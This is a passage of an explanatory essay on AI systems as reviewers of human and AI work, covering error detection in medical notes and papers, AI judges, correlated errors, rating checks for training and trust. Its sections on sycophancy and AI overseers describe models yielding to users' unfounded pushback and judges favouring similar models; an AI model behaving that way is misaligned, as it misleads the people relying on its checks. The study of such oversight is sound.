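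Zhang and Beheshti also looked at the evidence the models cited. On the largest English set, they examined pairs in which a model had flagged both the faulty note and its corrected version. In about 70 per cent of these, the model had correctly identified the sentence containing the error in the faulty note. In 38 per cent, it had also cited the corrected sentence in the other note as an error. The models could often find the relevant sentence without being able to tell whether it was wrong. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that the models may have found it partly because the sentence that names the diagnosis is an obvious one to cite.

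The language of the notes and the wording of the prompt also changed how often models flagged errors. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36 per cent of the Chinese notes and 69 per cent of the Japanese ones. An instruction to prefer "no error" in doubtful cases made seven models switch from flagging most notes to flagging few on at least one set, but it did little to help them distinguish notes with errors from notes without.

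The study's main weakness is that it tested fairly small models, well behind the leading ones. The one commercial model, GPT-5 mini, got both notes right in 42.3 per cent of pairs on the largest English set, against 24.3 per cent for the best open-weight model. It got both wrong in only about 4 per cent. The pairs also contain only substitutions, so they don't test whether a model notices a missing allergy or a test that nobody ordered. Zhang and Beheshti did not ask doctors to judge the pairs. *MEDEC* (2024), the earlier study that supplied the largest English set, had two doctors check 569 notes, and both detected errors more accurately than the best model of the time. No similar test has compared doctors with the models of late 2026, and the trial manuscripts suggest that the 2024 result is a poor guide to how doctors would compare now.

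### Criticisms of real papers

There is no definitive list of the mistakes in a published paper, so someone has to judge whether each criticism is right. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which could also read the supplementary files, inspect the authors' code and search the web. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the correct ones from 0 to 2 for importance and, for those rated above 0, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The composite score is the share of all criticisms that were correct, rated 2 for importance and supported by enough evidence.

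| Reviewer | Correct | Importance if correct (0–2) | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat each paper's best human reviewer on the composite score. The other two models had smaller leads that could be due to chance. All three models were wrong more often than the best human, but they scored higher overall because their correct criticisms tended to matter more. GPT-5.2 and Claude also supported theirs slightly better.

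The study's rules may have influenced this result. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers averaged almost nine and could include every small point they noticed. A limit of five encourages reviewers to leave out trivial points, which raises the average quality of their criticisms. Kim and colleagues' later tests suggest the effect may be small. When they raised the limit from five to fifteen for a newer model, GPT-5.4, the share of its criticisms that passed all three checks stayed at about 95 per cent, but an AI did the judging in those tests. The original instructions also told the AI reviewers to support each point with quotations, which favoured them on evidence and probably let the scientists guess which reviews came from a machine.

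Twenty-six per cent of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made. The scientists rated 82 per cent of these correct, about the same share as for the other AI criticisms, but were less likely to consider them highly important.

A second and third AI reviewer added less. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different reviewers. Both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21 per cent of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3 per cent of pairs from two humans. One human reviewer repeated only about 26 per cent of another's criticisms. A single AI reviewer repeated 27 per cent of a human's criticisms, and all three AI reviewers together covered only 46 per cent.

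This study can't show what share of mistakes the AI reviewers found, because nobody has a full list of what was wrong with the papers. All 82 papers were also eventually published, so it provides little evidence about whether AI reviewers can catch a paper that a journal should reject. The AI reviewers did best on importance, but the scientists often disagreed about how important a criticism was. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they chose the same level 60 per cent of the time.

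In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker on published AI papers that had already passed review. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that the average number of objective errors, such as mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures, rose from 3.8 per paper at NeurIPS in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The checker produced both counts, so its false alarms and misses affect them. Authors can often tell at once whether a reported error in their own paper is real. In a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML in 2026, 35 per cent said that a Google tool had found errors in their manuscripts. That figure depends on who chose to answer, and it doesn't show how many false alarms the researchers had to read.

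### When one AI judges another

Expert judges are expensive, and many researchers now use a second AI system instead. For *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) took 134 reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on colleagues' drafts, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. GPT-5.5, the main judge, then compared the human and AI reviews. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors, who judged ten randomly chosen pairs, preferred the AI review 87 per cent of the time.

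King and Worthington give two bad reasons why an AI judge might favour an AI reviewer. It may prefer text written by other models, and it may give high marks to reviews that are fluent but generic. To test for a preference for AI prose, they reworded the human reviews so that they read like the AI's. To test whether fluency was hiding empty or false comments, they compared what each review claimed with the paper itself. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

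A third problem, which is harder to test for, is that the reviewer and judge may share a false belief about the subject, perhaps because both learned it from the same textbooks. The judge will then approve the reviewer's mistake and mark down a human who was right. Using models from two companies, as King and Worthington did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Checking claims against the manuscript doesn't remove it either, because the manuscript can show whether a paper reports its sample size but not whether specialists would consider the sample too small. In Kim and colleagues' study, where specialists decided such questions, the AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best humans. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any of the models in that study, so it may have been more accurate, but the change from specialist judges to AI judges could also explain part of the difference between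 the two studies' results.

Agreement with human experts can mislead in the same way as F1, although it is the usual evidence that an AI judge is reliable. Kim and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with their scientists on 88 per cent of judgements about whether a criticism was correct, slightly more than the scientists agreed with one another. But the scientists had called roughly 85 per cent of the criticisms correct, so a judge that called every criticism correct would have agreed with them almost as often without identifying any incorrect ones.

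The former editors' judgements are therefore the better evidence. If all three judged all ten pairs, 87 per cent means 26 out of 30 judgements, which is a clear preference but covers only ten papers. They were also asked which review was better, not which found more mistakes. rapidPeer asks its reviewers to be constructive and to help the author revise, so a human reviewer who followed the instructions had little reason to look for a fatal flaw. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls the paper provocative but overclaimed. He also ran it through Claude Opus 5.5, whose critical review matched his opinion, although by his own argument that is weak evidence.

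King and Worthington have good evidence that academics may prefer an AI's comments on a draft to those of a well-paid colleague, but much less evidence about how many of the draft's mistakes either reviewer found. The study of trial manuscripts also used AI judges, but they had much less to decide because the study had an answer key.

### The mistakes that AI finds well

AI reviewers are most reliable when the evidence is in the documents they can read and an explicit standard defines what counts as wrong. Examples include faulty randomisation in a clinical trial and a prison term above the legal maximum. The comments that Kim and colleagues collected from the scientists in their study fit this pattern. Of 132 comments that praised the AI reviewers, 45 were about statistics and method, 28 about reading the authors' code, and 15 about contradictions between sections of a paper. One scientist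 was impressed that the AI had compared a paper's equations with its code, and said they rarely do this themselves because it takes too long. Much of the AI reviewers' advantage comes from doing slow checks like this one. Shah was right that this makes the comparison with human reviewers unfair, but it is also a good reason to use AI reviewers.

The same scientists found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. The most common, with 54 of the 260 critical comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing everything outsiders would need to repeat the analysis. This was true, but experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internal, and nobody expects authors to release it. Another 46 comments identified real issues but made demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

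Another 37 comments falsely claimed that something was missing from the paper. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution ignored a known bias in climate models, although the authors had devoted an equation and several lines of text to correcting it. A reviewer can show that a paper contains an error by finding one passage, but has to keep track of the whole paper and its supplements to show that something is missing. Kim and colleagues attribute the false claims to the models' limited working memory, which forces them to summarise long material and lose details. Authors can easily refute such claims by pointing to the relevant line.

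AI systems do worst at judging whether a piece of work is promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best result is weak evidence that a model can pick the better proposal. Other humans would agree with the experts an estimated 77 per cent of the time, so the experts' choices are also a shaky standard. In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, with no sign of the improvement that models had made in a year at finding errors in clinical trials.

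## Whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the person

A reviewer can correct a person's mistake only if it judges that case correctly. Two doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook will misjudge the same patients, so a second opinion from one would seldom help the other. An organisation therefore needs to know how often the reviewer errs on the cases its own staff get wrong, which the reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't show.

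### Two judges and one decision

Take a yes-or-no decision that a person gets wrong with probability *p* and an AI reviewer, judging the same case, gets wrong with probability *q*. If they erred independently, both would be wrong with probability *pq*. The correlation *r* between their errors measures the departure from independence. It is 0 if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, and positive if they tend to fail on the same cases. By definition, *r* is the gap between the actual joint error rate and *pq*, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Rearranging gives:

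P(both wrong) = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If the person errs in 20 per cent of cases and the reviewer in 10 per cent, then *pq* is 2 per cent and the square root is 12 per cent. For 100 decisions, the formula gives these results:

| | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Person wrong, reviewer right | 18 | 12 |
| Person right, reviewer wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
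| Disagreements | 26 | 14 |
| Reviewer right when they disagree | 69% | 86% |

The independent reviewer is right on 18 of the person's 20 mistakes, and the correlated one on only 12. The correlated reviewer looks better if only disagreements are counted, because it is right in 86 per cent of them. It makes ten mistakes, but eight are on cases the person also gets wrong, so only two cause false alarms. Shared errors make disagreement rarer but stronger evidence that the person is wrong. They also make agreement weaker evidence that the person is right. When the person and the reviewer agree, they are wrong about 3 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and 9 per cent if *r* is 0.5.

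With these error rates, *r* cannot exceed 0.67. At that maximum, all ten of the reviewer's mistakes are ones the person also makes. Every objection the reviewer raised would be right, but it would miss half of the person's mistakes.

If the reviewer's answer always prevailed, 90 decisions in 100 would be right in either column, and asking the person would add nothing. Independence helps only when someone can work out which side of a disagreement is right. A perfect arbiter would raise the total to 98 with the independent reviewer, but only to 92 with the correlated one.

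Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. To make a critical program safer, they can have several teams write it separately, in the hope that the versions won't fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 independently written programs, which failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had modelled the reason, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that half of all cases are hard, that the person errs on 35 per cent of the hard ones and 5 per cent of the easy ones, and that the reviewer errs on 18 and 2 per cent. Their overall error rates are then 20 and 10 per cent. If their errors were independent across all cases, both would be wrong in 2 per cent of them. But even if their errors are independent within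 each group, both are wrong in 3.2 per cent. A person and a machine are therefore likely to share some mistakes even if all they have in common is that they find the same cases hard.

### How the reviewer comes to share the person's errors

Most AI reviewers have something in common with the people they check, because they learned from human work. Ghanem cites a study in which GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, wrote programs for security-sensitive tasks. About 40 per cent of the programs contained exploitable flaws, which Ghanem traces to the public code the model learned from. A reviewer with the same training might pass a programmer's flaw because it resembles so much other code.

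Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people and models were wrong on the same questions, using 3,957 questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three paid raters answered 62.5 per cent correctly, and a Claude Sonnet model 65.3 per cent. Both were wrong on 22 per cent of the questions, compared with the 13 per cent expected if their errors were independent. On the held-out test questions, the error correlation was 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A group of people was therefore a more independent check on either model than the other model was. These figures don't show whether people and models shared errors because the models had inherited habits from people or because the questions were hard.

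A reviewer can also pick up a mistake from the person it is reviewing, if it reads their answer first. Everett and colleagues went back to 58 cases from their trial and compared the AI's list of diagnoses with the physician's. When the AI had seen the physician's three initial diagnoses, its supposedly independent list included all three in 48 per cent of cases. When the AI went first, the figure was 3 per cent, even though those physicians had read its list before writing their own. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

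Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, isolated the effect by showing AI judges an earlier score that was drawn at random and always below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models rated the same text lower when they saw the earlier score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its ratings by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5. In a classification task from industry, a wrong earlier label prevented 48 per cent of error corrections and turned about 10 per cent of correct judgements into errors. If the independent reviewer in the table lost 48 per cent of its corrections, it would catch about 9 of the person's 20 mistakes instead of 18. A warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce its effect on the ratings, though it helped somewhat in the industry task. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The prompts did not attribute the scores to a person,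 so a doctor's stated diagnosis might have a stronger or weaker effect.

Models also give way when a person argues with them. This tendency to side with the user's stated opinion is called *sycophancy*. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models endorsed a user's counterargument more often when it came as a reply in conversation than when they judged both views side by side. Detailed reasoning swayed them even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual feedback swayed them more than a formal critique, even when the user gave no reason. A clinician who answers a red warning with "no, I'm pretty sure it's bacterial" is therefore making the kind of objection that works well on a model, whether or not it is right.

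One remedy is to have the model judge the case in a separate run, without seeing the person's decision, and then compare the two decisions. Everett and colleagues told the model to think for itself, and that was not enough. But a model that hasn't seen the person's decision can't check the reasons for it. Penda's AI Consult, which sees the clinician's notes, can flag a medicine that doesn't fit the diagnosis, but it may also accept a wrong diagnosis because the clinician has already written it down. A clinic that wanted both kinds of check would need two runs, and someone would have to deal with the extra warnings.

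### Why ten AI reviewers are not ten opinions

Asking several AI systems helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves.

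Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model was right.

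Under a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families that had to decide how one sentence bears on another, for example whether it contradicts it. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent judges. Adding more models at that correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

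The newest models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if they erred independently. By the formula, the three were worth 1.4 independent judges.

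Errors in the answer key may explain part of this correlation. If 4 in 100 reference answers were wrong, models that scored 92 per cent and otherwise erred independently would still show a correlation of about 0.4, because they would all be marked wrong on the same defective items. Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels at random for ten weaker models and found little effect, but those models make so many real mistakes that a few bad labels hardly matter. For models that are nearly always right, the key could account for a much larger share of apparent errors, as the physics audits found.

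Weaker models can make a group of reviewers more independent, but they also add errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the group's effective size rose from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, because strong and weak models tend to fail on different questions. The vote of all eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 per cent without the weaker models.

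A human colleague may be the better addition if the aim is to find different problems. Kim and colleagues studied peer reviews of *Nature* papers and found that AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did.

### Checking the ratings that train AI

An independent reviewer is hardest to secure when an AI system checks the human ratings used to train AI. Developers pay people to score or compare a model's answers, then train the model to give answers that score well. If the raters reward a certain kind of error, the model learns to make it. A second model that checks the ratings has usually learned from similar ratings, so it may make the same mistakes as the raters.

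In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of other models' answers. It found errors in training data that people had rated flawless, so a model trained on human ratings can catch at least some of the raters' mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The paper also mentions a trade-off, since a critic that reports more real problems also makes more up.

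Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing the ratings between people and AI instead of having one review the other. Their AI rater searched the web to judge whether a sentence written by Gemini was accurate. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. If confidence was above 62 per cent, the AI's rating stood. Otherwise, the majority rating of several people replaced it.

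On 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7 per cent of the time, people alone 80.6 per cent, and the combination 89.3 per cent. The gain came from the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where people scored 71.3 per cent and the AI 60.5 per cent. When people saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, the combined score rose to 91.3 per cent. Showing the verdict along with the AI's reasoning or confidence made people do worse on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

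Confidence-based routing does not send people the errors that the AI makes confidently. These figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and that only about 111 of those were among the 280 sent to people. No person reviewed the rest, which were more than half of its errors. Jain and colleagues also found that the benefit of assistance did not last. Once the raters had practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the fullest form of assistance, with the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help.

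Jain later led two follow-up studies that tried routing on a wider range of tasks, with disappointing results. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, routing raised accuracy from 68.9 per cent for the AI alone to 69.3 per cent. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78 per cent. The AI's confidence was also much the same whether it was right or wrong, so it was little help in deciding when to ask a person.

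Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, since people could have corrected Sonnet on 12.7 per cent of the questions. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human or AI partner. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. People and the AI made different errors, but the routing rules failed to identify whose answer to use. Fact-checking may have been a favourable case, because there the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well and people could look things up.

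Shi and colleagues also tried giving people help from the AI before they answered. A list of three possible answers from Sonnet hardly changed the raters' overall accuracy, which fell from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. But the raters began to make Sonnet's mistakes, and their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The researchers did not establish that raters were randomly assigned to the two conditions, so differences between the groups could explain part of the change. However, a different kind of help, from Gemini, produced a similar drop. A developer who wants to use human ratings to check a model should therefore be wary of letting that model help produce them.

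### Can a model check the ratings it learned from?

Whether the model repeats the raters' mistakes depends on what kind they are. Suppose 20 of 100 ratings are wrong. Twelve are slips, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, and 8 come from a belief that most raters share, such as that a long and confident answer is probably true. Training on thousands of ratings averages out the slips, much as Dawes's equation removed an expert's day-to-day inconsistency, but it teaches the model the shared belief. The model then catches the 12 slips and repeats the other 8 mistakes. If it also makes 2 errors of its own, the result matches the *r* = 0.5 column of the table.

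If other raters who hold the same belief scored the test, the 8 shared mistakes would not show up. The model would appear to catch every mistake and to be right 98 per cent of the time, when it actually catches 60 per cent of mistakes and is right 90 per cent of the time. Jain and colleagues also took their reference labels from people. They chose high-quality raters, but any mistake those raters shared with the AI would still not show up in the results.

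A model trained on flawed labels won't necessarily repeat every flaw, because it has also learned from sources other than the raters. Goel and colleagues trained stronger "student" models on answers from weaker "teacher" models, which can make the student more accurate than its teacher. Across 12 pairs of models, the students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers, which suggests that they were using what they had already learned. The teachers were models, so the result may not carry over fully to human raters. Still, a model trained on the medical literature could catch a dangerous dose that a rater missed. It is less able to correct raters' judgement of which answers are helpful if it learned what "helpful" means mainly from them.

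A reviewer can be more independent when it uses evidence that did not come from ratings. Running a program shows whether it crashes, and a web search may turn up a document that contradicts both the rater and the model. Ghanem similarly argues that automatic code analysis and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the software faults they cover, but cannot show whether the specification itself was right.

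Ghanem also proposes a way to measure independence, which would work for ratings. The tester divides the reviewer's miss rate on the person's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes planted without regard to that person. In the example, the model misses 8 of the raters' 20 mistakes, or 40 per cent. If it missed only 10 per cent of planted ones, the ratio would be 4, showing that it tends to miss the same mistakes as the raters. A high score on planted errors doesn't by itself show whether the reviewer shares the person's blind spots. The best model's 96 per cent on the clinical trial manuscripts suggests that it doesn't share human reviewers' blind spots, but only for the types of error planted there.

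To use this test, the developer must first find the raters' real mistakes without just asking more raters. A specialist with enough time and the right tools can do this for a factual claim or a piece of code. But when raters judge which of two condolence letters is kinder, nobody has a better way to check their answer than asking other people. A model that agrees with the raters may have learned what kindness is or may have learned their prejudice about it, and the developer can't tell which from the agreement.

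## What makes an automated reviewer trustworthy

*Reliance* is acting on the reviewer's output, whether or not the reviewer deserves it, as when a clinician in Nairobi sees a red warning and takes an antibiotic off a treatment plan. The clinician may believe that the tool is usually right about antibiotics, or may just want the pop-up to go away. *Trust* is an attitude towards the tool, and the clinician has it only in the first case. *Trustworthiness* is whatever about the tool and its setting justifies relying on it. People can rely on a tool without trusting it, as a tennis player who distrusts Hawk-Eye has to, and a clinic can trust a tool that isn't trustworthy.

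### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers think that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* traces the distinction to Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that trusting people means depending on their goodwill, not just on their habits or fears. Katherine Hawley's account of trust replaces goodwill with commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you rely on the colleague. If the two of you have arranged to share lunch, you trust the colleague, and you may fairly feel betrayed if you go hungry. A shelf that collapses under a vase can disappoint you, but it can't betray you because it has made no commitment.

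*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies these accounts to AI. People can have confidence in an AI system, it can be competent, and they can be vulnerable to its mistakes. But it has no goodwill towards them, and nobody can hold it responsible, so it cannot betray them. Ryan classes a prediction from past performance as reliance, though some theorists call it "rational" trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him without trusting him. Ryan also worries that calling software trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

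In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) defend the notion of trustworthy AI, which Ryan rejects. On their account, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and a thing can have obligations of a kind because it has a function. A heart should pump blood, and a car's navigation system should find an accurate route. They read Hawley's lunch example as a contrast between predicting that something will happen and being entitled to expect it. Since there are facts about what a diagnostic system should do, its users can be entitled to expect the system to do it. They add that people ordinarily speak of trusting their cars, and that patients may refuse to rely on a good cancer-detecting system they don't trust.

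J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup criticise Kelp and Simion's account using the example of YouTube's recommender system. If its function is to keep people watching, it could perform that function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that it would then be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. The reply is consistent, but it means that calling a system trustworthy is only modest praise, since a Chinese court's deviation warnings could be thoroughly trustworthy at making judges conform.

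For a clinician looking at a red warning, the dispute matters less than it seems. Ryan has no objection to relying on a competent system, and Kelp and Simion don't claim that such a system cares about the patient. Either way, the clinician needs to know what the tool is supposed to do and whether it can do it.

### Trust in a stated contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines trust in terms of a contract, which is a statement of what the system should do. A person trusts an AI system to keep a contract if they believe that it can and accept the risk that it won't. For an AI reviewer, the contract might be to flag at least 80 per cent of the adult patients' prescriptions that break the clinic's guidelines, and at most 10 per cent of those that don't. A reviewer that can do this is trustworthy under that contract, but may not be trustworthy under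 the same contract for children.

Trust is *warranted*, in their terms, if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They suggest testing this by measuring how much people trust the system, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If a clinic's tool gets worse and the clinicians trust it as much as before, something else must be causing their trust, such as a well-designed screen. The clinicians' trust could be unwarranted even if the tool never failed.

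Jacovi and Miller also argue that a user who wants to trust a system to be correct needs to know which cases it gets right, not just its overall accuracy. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges 95 per cent of doses and 45 per cent of diagnoses. If it sees equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 70 per cent, which sounds poor. But a clinic that knows the breakdown can rely on it for doses and ignore it for diagnoses.

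The definition does not specify what a reviewer's contract should contain. Eight conditions are plausible, and a single counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary for every reviewer.

### Competence on the cases under review

A trustworthy reviewer must be competent, but a high accuracy score doesn't prove competence. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its accuracy was about 95 per cent, and fell to 48 per cent when they retrained it on randomly assigned labels. They took the drop as evidence that the original score did not come from overfitting, which means learning accidental patterns in the data. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal from their facial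 features.

Suppose a court used this network to review acquittals. The court would need to know how well the network separated guilty from innocent defendants among those whom prosecutors had charged and juries had acquitted. The network's score is no evidence about that, because it measures how well the network separated two particular collections of photographs.

Car makers exploited a similar gap in the diesel emissions scandal. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) explain that regulators checked emissions with a single, precisely defined driving test. This let manufacturers write software that recognised the test and turned off the emission cleaning at other times. Even if the regulators' measurements were accurate, they covered driving that hardly ever happened on a road.

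A trustworthy reviewer has to be competent on the cases it reviews, but nobody has to have measured that competence. If a program only compares prison terms with the legal maximum, a lawyer can read its rule and see that it is right. If a reviewer points out that a proof omits a case, a mathematician can confirm the omission without knowing how often the reviewer has been right before.

### When to object and when to stay silent

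Two reviewers can be equally good at telling sound decisions from mistaken ones but differ in how much doubt makes them object. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, measures sensitivity and the threshold for objecting separately. If a reviewer flags a share *h* of mistaken decisions (its hit rate) and a share *f* of sound ones (its false alarm rate), its sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*) and its threshold is *c* = −[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)] / 2, where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The lower *c* is, the more readily the reviewer objects. A reviewer with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent has a *d′* of 2.1 and a *c* of 0.2. If its threshold fell but its sensitivity stayed the same, it might flag 95 per cent of mistaken decisions and 32 per cent of sound ones, giving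 a *d′* of 2.1 and a *c* of −0.6.

The threshold can move for bad reasons. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI overseers check an assistant's answers to 19 requests, such as one for a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. Each recommendation either met all the criteria or broke exactly one, and the overseers could always see the customer review that exposed the fault. Only the presentation varied. The answer came either alone or with one of three records of the assistant's work: a four-step summary, a walk through each criterion, or a longer version of that walk-through with an added claim that the assistant had double-checked the criterion at issue. Templates generated these records, so a longer one did not reflect any extra checking.

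One might expect an impressive record to make an overseer gullible. In 4,551 judgements, it did not. The overseers caught at least 99 per cent of the wrong recommendations whatever the record looked like. But three of them rejected far more correct recommendations when the record was elaborate:

| False alarm rate | Unlabelled reviews, no record | Unlabelled reviews, longest record | Labelled reviews, no record | Labelled reviews, longest record |
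|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Two Claude Opus models changed much less. Their false alarm rates rose from 22 to 30 per cent and from 26 to 37 per cent when the reviews were unlabelled, and the record made no clear difference when the reviews were labelled.

The labels showed which restaurant each customer review was about. Without them, the overseer cited difficulty matching reviews to restaurants in about 60 per cent of its wrong rejections. Labels eliminated that complaint, but the three susceptible models still raised more false alarms as the record got longer. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the overseer counted a criterion as failed when no customer review had confirmed that the restaurant met it. A longer list of claims apparently gave it more chances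 to make this mistake.

Across all five overseers, with unlabelled reviews, false alarms rose from 39 to 60 per cent while *d′* stayed roughly the same. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, the share of correct flags would fall from 22 to 16 per cent. Chen and colleagues also calculated the outcomes for 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong. Without a record, the overseers would miss 7 errors and raise 195 false alarms, while with a detailed one they would miss none and raise 300. The detailed record would be worth having only if a missed error were at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

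These overseers were checking an AI assistant, and nobody has shown that a doctor's notes have the same effect. If they did, the doctors who documented their reasoning most carefully would receive the most unjustified warnings. An organisation can check for this by testing the reviewer on work known to be correct, with both short and long notes.

The right threshold for objecting depends on how harmful a missed mistake is compared with a false alarm. If a missed mistake does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, the reviewer should object whenever the probability of a mistake exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). When a miss is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10 per cent. A reviewer that reports a usable probability doesn't need a well-placed threshold of its own, because the clinic can choose one. But the probability has to distinguish the reviewer's correct judgements from its wrong ones.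 Qwen's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so no cut-off could have filtered out its false alarms.

If an automated reviewer tends to make the same errors as the person it reviews, its approval is weaker evidence that the person is right, but its objections are no less reliable. Its errors therefore need to differ from the person's when people treat its approval as a second opinion, but not when they use it only to catch slips.

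### A track record or an explanation

People who want to know whether a reviewer is right can look at its record or its reasons. Philosophers who favour the record call their view *reliabilism*. Alvin Goldman, its best-known defender, held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a good espresso machine, which is likely to make the next cup good as well.

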